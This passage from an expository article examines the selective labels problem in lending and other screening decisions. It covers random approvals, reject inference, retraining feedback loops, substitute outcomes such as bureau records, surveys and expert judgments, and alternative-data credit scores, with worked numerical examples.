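A lender considering only a slightly lower cut-off can hold the lottery among applicants just below the current one. If applicants scoring 640 to 659 have a bad rate of 15%, the lender could estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points by making 200 loans, at a cost of $12,000. To learn about applicants with much lower scores, it would need a wider sample. Mansouri had to estimate default risk below LendingClub's minimum score by extending a regression fitted to issued loans. Approving a random 2% of the 2012 applications below that score would have produced about 3,600 real outcomes.

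In targeted approval, the lender favors applicants it expects to learn most from, such as those whom two models score very differently. These loans may improve a model faster than the same number of randomly approved loans, but their bad rate does not represent that of refused applicants in general.

A lender that approves some refused applicants at higher rates than others can still estimate the default rate for all of them if it selects at random and records everyone's chance of approval. Suppose two models disagree about 1,000 of the 10,000 refused applicants. The lender approves 10% of these 1,000, and 40 of the 100 default. It approves 1% of the other 9,000, and 18 of the 90 default. The default rate in the sample is 58/190, or 31%. Weighting each approved applicant by the inverse of their chance of approval gives an estimate for all refused applicants of (40 × 10 + 18 × 100)/10,000,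 or 22%. This correction requires overlap, which means the 9,000 must also have some chance of approval.

### The feedback loop in retraining

Lenders often retrain their models on recent loans. Unless they approve some rejected applicants at random, each model determines which outcomes will be available to train the next one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a simple example of how this can go wrong, in which every applicant would repay.

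In the example, 10% of applicants have a feature x equal to 1, and 90% have x equal to −1. The model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to a maximum, B. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender approves everyone whose score, θx, is at least 0. The loop works as follows:

1. The lender starts with any θ above 0. Applicants with x = 1 get loans, and the other 90% do not.
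2. All the borrowers repay.
3. The lender retrains the model on these borrowers. A larger θ raises their estimated chance of repayment, which fits the data better, so θ rises to B.
4. The larger θ also lowers the estimate for people with x = −1, and there are no repayment records to correct it.

If B is 3, the model gives borrowers a 95% chance of repaying and everyone else a 5% chance. Its approvals look perfect because every borrower repays. But if we knew everyone's outcome, the best value of θ would be 0, and the lender would approve all applicants.

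This model is unusually rigid, because raising the estimate for one group automatically lowers it for the other. A more flexible model would not have to rate the refused group as risky, but the lender's data would not prevent it from doing so.

Random approvals can break the loop if the lender weights them correctly. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and the lender randomly approves 18 (2%) of the 900 it would refuse, all of whom repay. If retraining counts each of the 18 as 50 people, θ falls to 0 and the lender approves everyone. If the lender adds the 18 to its 100 other borrowers without weighting them, θ falls only to about 1.7. The model then gives the refused group a 15% chance of repaying, and the lender keeps refusing them.

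The paper instead proposes training the model against pessimistic assumptions about refused applicants. It limits how pessimistic these assumptions can be by capping how much the chance of repayment can differ between people with similar features. In a simulated lending market, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome. But a lender with a strict cut-off can't estimate the cap from approved applicants alone. The main experiments assume the cap is known, and an additional experiment estimates it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

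### When accuracy rises and screening gets worse

In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several reject inference methods in a retraining cycle of this kind. They found that accuracy could rise while the model became much worse at screening out defaulters, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would think its model was getting better.

Suppose that of 1,000 borrowers, 900 repaid and 100 defaulted. One model would refuse 60 of the defaulters and 80 of the repayers, so it is right about 880 people. Another would refuse only 10 of the defaulters and 5 of the repayers, so it is right about 905 and is more accurate, even though it misses 90% of the defaulters.

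Scarone and Baeza-Yates then simulated a lender that deliberately approved some of the applicants its model rejected. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but the model became better at screening out defaulters when the lender approved some. A lender that judged such a test by accuracy would therefore decide against running it. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. The results were consistent across two machine learning methods and three datasets, from LendingClub, the Chinese lending platform PPDai and credit card customers in Taiwan.

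The cost may be higher for a real lender. The simulations included outcomes for "rejected" applicants only because the people in these datasets had already received credit. Applicants whom real lenders turned away would probably default more often. A rate of 2% to 5% may also provide enough data to detect a problem but not enough to fix it.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated the cycle without reject inference. They trained a model on a random sample of borrowers, used it to approve new applicants, and retrained it on the growing set of borrowers. For comparison, they trained another model on everyone's outcomes. In nearly every case, the accuracy of the lender's model fell slightly, but its recall rose, meaning it approved a larger share of the people who would repay.

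This increase in recall came partly from how the lender's records grew. Suppose the first sample contains 500 people who would repay, and the model would approve 400 of them, a recall of 80%. Later rounds add 500 approved borrowers who repay. Recall is now 900/1,000, or 90%, even if the model is no better, because the people it wrongly refused in later rounds never entered the records.

The two papers report opposite changes in accuracy, possibly because only the later one used reject inference. Their other findings are easier to reconcile. In the 2025 simulations, the share of borrowers wrongly approved also rose, and a model that approves too readily will correctly identify more of the people who repay but miss more of those who default.

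### Balancing learning against losses

A lender could also make some chance of approval a permanent part of its policy. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, explain why this may be better than a fixed cut-off. If r(X) is the chance that someone with features X repays, c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even, and π(X) is the chance that its policy approves them, then

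expected profit per applicant = average of π(X) × (r(X) − c)

A lender that knew r(X) exactly would do best to approve everyone above c and refuse everyone below it. In practice, it has only an estimate. Suppose it breaks even at 80% and has always refused market traders, who would in fact repay 90% of the time. No traders appear in its records, so a policy that approves them has the same measured profit as one that refuses them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a policy chosen from such records can therefore remain worse than the best one.

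One recommendation is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. For example, a lender might approve 95% of strong applicants, 30% of borderline ones and 2% of weak ones, then weight each outcome by the inverse of that applicant's chance of approval. This weighting requires the chances to depend only on recorded features.

Their method aims for the best final policy and does not count the money lost along the way. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, does count it, in a simpler setting where all applicants look the same. After n loans, with an estimated repayment rate of p, the value of being able to keep lending is

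V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ × [p × V after a repayment + (1 − p) × V after a default]}

p − c is the expected profit on the next loan. The term in square brackets is the value of future lending once the lender has seen whether that loan is repaid. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later profits count for less. The lender should approve the next applicant if the total is positive, which it can be even when p is below c.

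Suppose a new group repays at either 90% or 60%, and the lender thinks both rates are equally likely. With a break-even rate of 80%, each loan gains 0.10 units on average in the first case and loses 0.20 in the second. A test of 200 loans has an expected loss of 10 units, but it would almost certainly show which rate is true. The lender could then make another 1,000 loans and earn 100 units if the rate is 90%, or stop lending if it is 60%. The expected gain from those later loans is 50 units, so the test is worth its cost.

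Wei proves that the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. But once the lender stops approving people, it receives no new information and never starts again. An unlucky run of early defaults could therefore permanently shut out a group that would have repaid. If the lender instead maximizes its long-run average profit, without discounting, the best policy always keeps some chance of approval. Both results assume the lender learns each outcome before it considers the next applicant, which is unrealistic for most loans.

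*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) suggests that favoring uncertain cases can also change who gets selected. The researchers built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives candidates a bonus when their chance of being hired is uncertain. It might prefer a candidate with an estimated 10% chance, give or take 8 points, to one with a 12% chance, give or take 1 point. Using records from a Fortune 500 company, the researchers estimated that the algorithm would select candidates who were more likely to be hired, and more diverse as a group, than those chosen by human screeners. A conventional model also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

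The company did not use the algorithm to select candidates for this study, so the researchers had to estimate how people it had never interviewed would have done. Even in live use, the algorithm would not choose a random sample of candidates. To measure the quality of everyone it rejects, an employer would still need to interview a random sample of them.

Random approvals also matter for measuring fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers equal opportunity, the standard that people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in every group. If a lender measures the gap between groups only among approved applicants, it is always zero, because everyone in the data was approved. The researchers' algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and encourages approvals where those predictions are least reliable.

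The researchers tested the new algorithm in a simulated lending market where a borrower's credit score rose after repayment and fell after default. A policy optimized only for profit had a true gap of 38 percentage points between groups. Three algorithms with fairness constraints, which used only approved applicants' outcomes, had gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender's funds, which started at 1,000 units, averaged 1,246, compared with 1,625 under the profit-only policy. A version that always rejected the weakest applicants had a gap of 5 points and average funds of 1,326. In a simulation of school admissions, the improvement was much smaller, and no algorithm met the researchers' target.

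### Objections to approval by chance

Random approval will put some people into debt they can't repay. In the example with 200 loans, about 50 people default every month, and a default can damage a person's credit record for years. Duarte and Fonseca, in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found that a lower score can itself cause further defaults. They studied a scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one, and compared people on either side of the 14-day limit. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by 5 points on average. This did not affect defaults among people with clean records, but it raised them by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had negative marks. Refused applicants probably include many people with such marks.

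However, 150 of the 200 borrowers repay loans that the lender would otherwise have refused them, although learning whether those loans left them better off requires trials of borrower welfare. If the test leads the lender to change its policy, many later applicants could benefit too. A lender can reduce the harm by making smaller loans or by not reporting defaults to credit bureaus, but both changes may affect what it is trying to measure. For example, someone who can repay $100 may not be able to repay $500. Excluding the riskiest applicants would prevent some defaults but leave the lender with no evidence about them. Lenders may have to exclude these applicants in places such as Britain, where they must check that borrowers can afford a loan.

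The argument for random approval is weaker when a mistake can hurt other people. A court that released defendants by lottery would expose possible victims to a risk they had not agreed to.

Consent is difficult even in lending. Applicants asked for the loan, but they may assume from an approval that the lender thinks they can afford it. The lender could tell them that they did not meet its usual standard and were chosen by lottery. Some would then turn down the offer, so the results would describe only those who accepted. Those results are still useful if the lender plans to give later applicants the same warning, but less so if it plans to approve them without it.

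A uniform lottery gives two identical applicants the same chance of a loan, though it may also seem unfair if only one of them gets it. A strict cut-off, by contrast, can refuse someone for being a single point short. The lender also doesn't need to refuse anyone it would normally approve, unless it has a fixed amount to lend. Targeted samples are harder to defend because they give some refused applicants a better chance than others, and the lender needs a good reason for the difference.

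Outcomes can also take too long to arrive. If a lender defines default over 12 months, it won't have complete results for January's loans until the following January, and the economy or its applicants may have changed by then. Early missed payments provide faster but less certain evidence. In the meantime, a phased launch with stopping rules can limit losses.

Applicants may change their behavior once they know about the lottery. Someone who applies every month with a 2% chance of random approval has about a 22% chance of getting a loan within a year. Persistent applicants would then be overrepresented among those approved at random, and they may be more desperate for money. The lender can prevent this by drawing once for each person and keeping the result for a year. It is harder to predict what will happen if the lender later approves such people routinely, because a more lenient policy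 may attract people who would never have applied for a 2% chance.

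## Substitute outcomes from other records, surveys and experts

A lender that can't afford to approve people at random, or can't wait a year for the results, may still find a substitute for the missing outcomes. Refused applicants may have a repayment record with another lender, a survey may measure what the lender wants to know, or experts may be able to judge what would have happened.

### Loans from other lenders

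Credit bureaus compile repayment data from many lenders, so the lender with 1,000 applicants could ask a bureau what happened to the 400 people it refused. Suppose 250 of them took out a similar loan elsewhere within six months, and 40 of the 250 (16%) defaulted. If each of them would have had the same outcome on the first lender's loan, the bad rate among all 1,000 applicants is between 7% and 22%, compared with 3% to 43% without the bureau's data. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 150 people who got no loan. If they would also have defaulted at 16%, the bad rate would be 9.4%.

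People may not repay two lenders equally reliably, for example because the other lender may have charged more interest or lent a smaller amount. The first lender can partly check this by measuring how often its own borrowers who also have loans elsewhere default on one loan but not the other. Treating the 150 like the 250 is harder to justify, because several lenders may have turned the 150 down.

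Lenders already use substitute repayment records in this way. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013), in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, evaluated the practice for US credit cards using a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. They found that validating scores only on accepted applicants can be misleading. Ignoring refused applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecast default rates but had little effect on how well the scores ranked people. Similarly, in the British lender's data, knowing the overall bad rate helped more than improving the ranking.

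Even a nationally representative sample of bureau records leaves out people who have no bureau record. The records also show no new loan for people who were refused by every lender, gave up after the first refusal, or borrowed from a lender that doesn't report to the bureau. Other lenders' decisions therefore create another selective labels problem, because a person with no credit file appears in the data only after some lender approves them.

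### Allowed payments as stand-ins for blocked ones

An institution can also look for substitutes in its own records, among cases it narrowly approved. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this on payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A large language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments at levels 4 and 5. Customers usually dispute fraudulent payments that the system allows, which reveals the error, but no later outcome reveals that a blocked payment was legitimate.

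The system updates its rules every week. Some new rules block suspicious level-3 payments, and the evidence for these comes from real outcomes. Others release level-4 payments that look safe. To estimate how much fraud a release rule would let through, the system uses the known outcomes of level-3 payments that it allowed and that have the same features. This assumes that payments with those features are about equally risky at both levels.

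The researchers could test that assumption because Coinbase's live system had allowed all 16,140 payments in their dataset, 813 of which were fraudulent. They ran the updates once with the stand-in outcomes and once with the true ones. The table compares the results with those of a conventional fraud model.

| Weekly updates | Change in share of fraud caught | Change in share of fraud caught, by value | Payments blocked |
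|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.0 points | −7.6 points | 5.97% |
| Using stand-in outcomes | +12.3 points | +11.7 points | 6.08% |
| Using true outcomes | +15.0 points | +14.2 points | 6.55% |

With the stand-ins, the system chose the same type of release rule as with the true outcomes but made it slightly too broad, so it blocked about 76 fewer payments and missed about 22 more frauds. One would expect this error if level-3 payments are somewhat safer than level-4 payments with the same features.

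The test is less informative about payments that look much riskier. The data exclude payments that the live system had already blocked, and the release rules never apply to level 5. Similarly, a lender with a minimum score of 660 could reasonably use borrowers just above the cut-off to represent applicants who scored 655, but not those who scored 550.

### A poverty survey in Togo

An institution can sometimes measure what its records lack. In 2020, the government of Togo wanted to extend Novissi, an emergency cash program, to the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (its smallest administrative units). It had no register of household incomes, and the last census, from 2011, had not measured wealth or poverty. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government choose recipients by estimating poverty from mobile phone records, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone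 data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

To get labels, Togo's statistics institute interviewed phone subscribers who appeared to live in the eligible areas. Each interview took about 40 minutes, and the survey produced 8,915 usable responses in two weeks. Only 35% of the people selected completed it. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents whose phone use resembled that of nonrespondents. This correction also relies on selection on observables, here for answering a survey rather than getting a loan.

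The interviews were too short to measure each household's consumption, so the researchers estimated it with a proxy means test, a formula that uses simpler facts about the household. The formula accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption. The researchers used its estimates as the ground truth for both training and evaluating the phone model.

They also simulated a national program using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019 that measured consumption directly. The program had enough money for 29% of people in the eligible areas, so the table shows how many of the poorest 29% each method would have reached. The AUC here measures how well a method separates the poorest 29% from everyone else.

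| Targeting method | AUC, rural program | Poorest 29% reached, rural program | AUC, national simulation | Poorest 29% reached, national simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 0.70 | 47% | 0.73 | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 0.64 | 39% | 0.66 | 45% |
| Poorest cantons | 0.59 | 33% | 0.68 | 48% |
| Lowest phone spending | 0.57 | 32% | 0.63 | 40% |
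| Informal workers, the program's original rule | 0.45 | 22% | 0.46 | 24% |
| Poorest occupation | 0.61 | 41% | 0.69 | 52% |
| Proxy means test for every household | No data | No data | 0.85 | 63% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural program, but it would have missed 53% of the poorest people. Nationally, paying agricultural workers, the poorest occupational group, would have reached slightly more of the poorest than the model. A proxy means test for every household would have done better than either method, but Togo had no register with the necessary data.

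These figures also leave out people without phone records. The national survey covered 6,171 households, but the researchers could match only 4,171 of them to recent phone activity, so the evaluation omitted about a third. Among the remaining households, the model was not systematically more likely to exclude women than men. But only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, and a check limited to phone users can't detect the exclusion of people without phones.

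Other people dropped out before the model could score them. Recipients needed a voter card, and only about 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 29% of eligible people therefore completed registration, and some of them had no recent phone activity to score.

A program can give priority to people without records. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty program in Afghanistan, the phone-based method ranked households without phones first. This treats the lack of a phone as a sign of poverty, an assumption researchers can check with a household survey. Novissi could not do the same because it paid people through their phones.

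Survey labels also go out of date. When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, accuracy fell by 4% to 6% and the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%. Aiken and colleagues note that these losses were nearly as large as the model's advantage over geographic targeting. Accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

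A later randomized trial tested whether phone data could also show if the payments had helped. The trial covered 49,083 people, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that recipients surveyed at the end had better food security and mental health, and felt better off, than the comparison group. Estimates from phone data did not show similar benefits. Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone data predict short-term changes badly in a population where most people start out similarly poor. A model that ranks people by poverty reasonably well may therefore be unable to detect when their lives improve.

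Novissi's problem was easier than a lender's in that interviewers can measure whether someone is poor before the government decides whether to pay them. A lender cannot observe how someone would have repaid a loan they never received. It could survey people without credit files about their income or whether they keep up with rent, but it would have to assume that the answers predict repayment.

### Consistent expert decisions as labels

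Past decisions may contain information about missing outcomes. Contraction and related methods learn from cases where officials disagree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) instead uses cases where experts almost always make the same decision, and treats that decision as the label.

They applied the method to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. Staff decide which calls to investigate. The county's risk model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, an outcome the county can use only if staff investigated the call. The method works as follows:

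1. Train a model to predict the staff's decisions from the recorded facts. Every call has a decision, so this step has no missing labels.
2. Find the calls where the model is at least 95% sure of the decision.
3. Drop calls where that confidence depends on only a few staff members. To find these, estimate how much the prediction would change if each person's past decisions counted slightly more.
4. Use the staff's decision as the label for the remaining calls, and the recorded outcome for all others.
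5. Train the final model on this mixture of labels.

The third step matters because only one person decides each call, and staff on different shifts receive different kinds of calls. Without it, one night worker's habits could look like a consensus.

This method can provide labels where there is no overlap. For example, if staff never investigate a certain kind of call, the method can label all such calls as low risk. It also tends to leave out decisions that depended on something the caller said, because the recorded facts alone would not predict those decisions with 95% confidence. Any unmeasured confounding among the other calls remains.

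In practice, the method may add few of the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tested a simpler version on the same county's data. Staff decisions to investigate were often predictable, but decisions not to investigate rarely were. The extra labels therefore did not change the model's overall ranking performance.

The later study used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk model. The researchers judged the models partly on two outcomes not used in training: whether a social worker found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. A model trained only on placements often failed to prioritize families with these outcomes. A model trained only on staff decisions was much worse at predicting placements. The combined model was considerably better than the placement model on the two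 new outcomes and about as good at predicting placements.

All these results come from investigated calls, so they don't show whether the model is right about families nobody visited. They are better evidence that staff consider risks the placement label leaves out. Even that evidence is indirect, because social workers at the same agency decide whether allegations are substantiated and may share the hotline staff's beliefs.

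### When every expert makes the same mistake

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of decisions and outcomes can't confirm that experts are right when they agree. To test what happens when experts are wrong, they simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients should get priority. They used real patients' vital signs but invented the patients' needs, so they knew who should have been given priority.

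When the experts judged some patients well and others badly, the method raised the AUC from about 0.80 to 0.86. The AUC was still 0.82 when half the experts refused priority to every woman, because the other half's decisions prevented a consensus. But when all 20 experts did so, the AUC fell to 0.60, much lower than the AUC from ignoring the experts.

In that case, a large change in how many women the model selected was a warning sign. The gap between men's and women's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations with milder bias. However, a shift can also mean that the experts have corrected a flaw in the recorded outcomes, so someone who knows the field has to interpret it.

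The same failure could easily happen in lending. If every loan officer refuses people without a credit file because of company policy, the method will label them all as defaulters, just as the simplest form of reject inference does.

### Doctors' estimates of recovery

Experts can also review each case and estimate the missing outcome directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* studies 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because 867 had life support withdrawn and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

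Independent experts read anonymized summaries of these 1,429 cases and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories ranging from no chance to more likely than not. Each patient received three to five estimates, and most estimates were 1% or lower.

The researchers trained models that gave different amounts of weight to these estimates. The table shows the AUC and the Brier score for the 1,068 patients with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the predictions were from the experts' average estimate for the other patients.

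| Weight on experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models looked equally good by AUC, but the first gave patients with unknown outcomes far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, while the patients with unknown outcomes were generally much sicker.

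The other two models came closer to the experts by lowering their predictions for everyone, including patients who recovered. They also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes, which pushed predictions down further. This made their predictions much worse for patients with known outcomes. Predicting a 68% chance for every one of these patients would give a Brier score of about 0.218, better than either model's.

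A model that agrees with the experts may still be wrong. Doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, and those deaths then seem to confirm the expectation. Experts who learned from such cases may be too pessimistic in the same way as the doctors who made the original decisions. Researchers could measure the experts' accuracy by mixing in patients with known outcomes, without telling the experts which they were, but this would test them only on patients whose treatment continued long enough to reveal the outcome.

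### Cost, delay and coverage

Past expert decisions and new expert estimates differ enough in cost to list separately.

| Substitute | Cost | Delay | People with no records | Old errors it may import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from other lenders | Low if the lender already buys bureau data | Little for past applicants, but recent loans need time to default | Missing until some lender approves them | Other lenders' mistaken refusals |
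| Field survey | High, with nearly 6,000 hours of interviews in Togo | Weeks | Included if interviewers can reach them | Few from past decisions, but the survey may measure the wrong thing |
| Past expert decisions | Low | None | Included only if experts decided their cases | Any bias that nearly all experts share |
| New expert estimates | High, with at least 4,287 assessments in the cardiac arrest study | As long as the reviews take | Included only if there is enough information to judge | Beliefs formed under past decisions |

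A field survey is the best of these substitutes for people with no records, provided it doesn't depend on the same records as the model. A phone survey will miss people without phones, so an institution has to send interviewers in person to include them. Using AI models as judges would make expert estimates much cheaper, but the models' judgments would also need checking against real outcomes.

A lender can test any of these substitutes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it estimates from other lenders' records that 16% of refused applicants would default. If 50 of 200 randomly approved applicants default (25%), the estimate is too low. The lender could then adjust it instead of paying for a much larger random sample.

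## Alternative-data credit scoring in use

To assess people with no credit file, a lender needs other information about them. Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms that work on credit scores from alternative data, more than three-quarters of which started in the past decade. The most common input is transaction data from bank statements, mobile money, digital wallets or shop payment terminals. Some firms also use utility payments, location, phone use or psychometric tests. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020) note that millions of people in India have never had a bank loan but use a mobile phone, shop online and are active on social media.

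A score built from alternative data may come with thousands of repayment records, but a lender needs to know who the borrowers were before it can tell how useful those records are for judging people without credit files.

### From bank transactions to a score

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, built scores from US bank records for the nonprofit FinRegLab. They started with lists of transactions, each with a date, an amount, the bank's description and a category such as rent or salary. An aggregator, a company that collects bank data with customers' permission, had assigned the categories. The researchers then:

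1. Removed transfers between a person's own accounts by matching equal debits and credits within three days of each other. Otherwise, moving $500 from savings to checking would look like $500 of income.
2. Identified regular income and bills. A payment counted as recurring if it was over $50 and arrived weekly, every two weeks or monthly, with at least three similar payments in three months.
3. Calculated features such as the ratio of recurring debt payments to income and the number of days since the last overdraft.
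4. Trained models to predict default from these features.

The third step produced 1,976 features, though the simpler models typically used only 10 to 20. Many of the choices were judgment calls. For example, the researchers counted days with an overdraft instead of overdraft fees, because banks charge for overdrafts differently.

Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, describe a common way to turn a feature into part of a score. The lender divides the feature into bands and calculates each band's weight of evidence:

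weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers in the band / share of all defaulters in the band)

Suppose the lender with 600 borrowers gets their bank records and counts the days each account was overdrawn in the 90 days before the loan.

| Days below zero | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 342 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| 1 to 4 | 171 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 5.0% | 0 |
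| 5 or more | 57 (10%) | 9 (30%) | 13.6% | −1.10 |

With only this feature, the log-odds of repayment are ln(570/30) plus the weight of evidence. For someone with five or more days below zero, the log-odds are 2.94 − 1.10 = 1.84, a default risk of about 14%. With several features, a logistic regression multiplies each weight of evidence by a coefficient and adds the results.

The lender can now score anyone with a bank account, including people with no credit file, but all the numbers in the table come from people its old policy approved.

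### US borrowers' bank accounts

Zhao and Cochran tested their scores on people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. A credit bureau had matched its records to the aggregator's data. The outcome was serious default within 12 months, such as falling 90 days behind or going bankrupt. After excluding people with poor bank data or no main checking account, they had 424,546 observations and a serious default rate of 2.25%.

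The table shows the AUC of each model on loans the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Data used | Logistic regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data only | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Credit bureau data only | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Credit bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Commercial credit score and bank data | 0.870 | 0.872 |

The commercial score alone had an AUC of 0.866. Bank data therefore predicted default well without any credit history, but it added only 0.002 to 0.004 to the AUC when the lender already had a score or a full credit file. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning on the same bureau data made a larger difference.

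The researchers also simulated a cautious lender that approves people with an estimated default risk below 3%. Logistic regression on bureau data approved 65.2% of the sample. Adding bank data raised the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, switching to machine learning raised it by 2.5, and doing both raised it by 3.0.

Adding bank data to the commercial score in a logistic regression raised approval rates for some groups but not others. Approvals of people with recent serious payment problems rose from 9.6% to 11.1%, while approvals of people with low or moderate incomes fell from 41.4% to 38.2%. The share of defaulters approved in the lower-income group also fell, from 6.2% to 5.2%, so the extra data did detect some real risk.

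Everyone in the study had obtained credit from some lender. Zhao and Cochran argue that this is less of a problem than it would be with one lender's records, because some people refused by one lender got a loan from another, and their sample includes people at every level of credit score. These arguments are reasonable for people with low scores but don't help much with people who have no score.

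The data included only about 2,000 people whom the most widely used scores could not rate, and about 3,000 more who had a score but no more than two credit accounts. The researchers published no performance results for either group because both were too small. If these 5,000 people defaulted at the average rate, the quarter of the data reserved for testing would contain about 28 defaulters from the two groups. An AUC of 0.80 estimated from so few defaulters would have a margin of error of about 0.10, many times the gain from adding bank data to a credit score.

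Zhao and Cochran believe the benefits would be greater for people with little credit history, but say their data can't confirm this. They estimate that lenders could use bank data to score 18 to 40 million US adults who lack robust credit histories. The upper figure exceeds the roughly 32 million adults the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted as having no score in 2020. Even if lenders can calculate scores for these people, the scores may not be accurate.

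A related study, *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025), found that bank-statement data improved predictions more for some small-business owners who struggle to get credit. It used about 38,000 loans that two online lenders made between 2015 and 2024. Adding bank-statement data to a model with the owner's credit score and the age of the business raised the AUC by 0.011 overall. The gain was 0.015 for owners with credit scores below 700 and 0.023 for those whose businesses were also under five years old.

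The two lenders accepted a wider range of businesses than many lenders would, so these results are more informative about marginal borrowers than a bank's records would be. However, the lenders' underwriting data included bank-statement figures, so low balances may look less risky among approved businesses than they would among all applicants. Plaid, which supplies bank data to lenders, helped fund the study.

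In April 2026, FinRegLab (2026) announced a project that will follow small businesses' bank accounts over time, beginning with borrowers from community lenders. The data should provide better evidence about how businesses fare after getting a loan, but not about businesses that were refused one.

### Phone records and online behavior

In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied a South American phone company that gave its customers credit, and matched call records to whether customers repaid. Among people with thin credit files, the phone data predicted default better than credit bureau data did, including when the researchers tested the model on a different time period. The model worked about as well for people with no financial history.

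The people without financial histories had received credit, so the researchers could observe whether they repaid. This is much stronger evidence than a score calculated for people who never had a loan. But the borrowers were all customers of one company, and they may have had an unusually strong reason to pay if they risked losing their phone service.

The riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. This difference is useful for setting prices or limits, but it doesn't identify which customers will default. If 5% of the safest fifth defaulted, 14% of the riskiest fifth would default and 86% would repay.

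In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Berg, Burg and colleagues analyzed about 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Details such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase predicted failure to pay with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a credit bureau score and 0.74 for both together. The data cover only customers whom the shop trusted to pay later, and whether someone pays a furniture bill may be a poor guide to whether they would repay a loan over several years.

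### Borrowers whom a conventional model would refuse

The US lending platform Upstart uses information such as education and work history alongside credit records. In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results that Upstart had reported to it under a regulatory agreement. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model, and the average interest rate for approved borrowers was 16% lower.

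These figures describe approvals and prices, so they don't show whether the additional borrowers repaid, which an analyst would need to know to evaluate the change. They can also understate how often the two models disagree. If the conventional model approved 100 people and Upstart's approved 127, Upstart's might have added 27 people and dropped nobody, or added 60 and dropped 33.

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) comes closer to this, using loan records from a major online lending platform. The researchers estimate that a conventional model would have made applicants about 70% more likely to be refused. The people who benefited most from the platform's model, whom they call "invisible primes", had low credit scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted.

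The platform had lent to these people, so their repayment is on record. That record is good evidence that a conventional score can miss safe borrowers and that other data can help find some of them. It does not show that low-scoring applicants are generally safe, since the platform chose the ones it considered the best risks. It also does not show how well applicants refused by both models would have repaid.

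### Thin files and noisy scores

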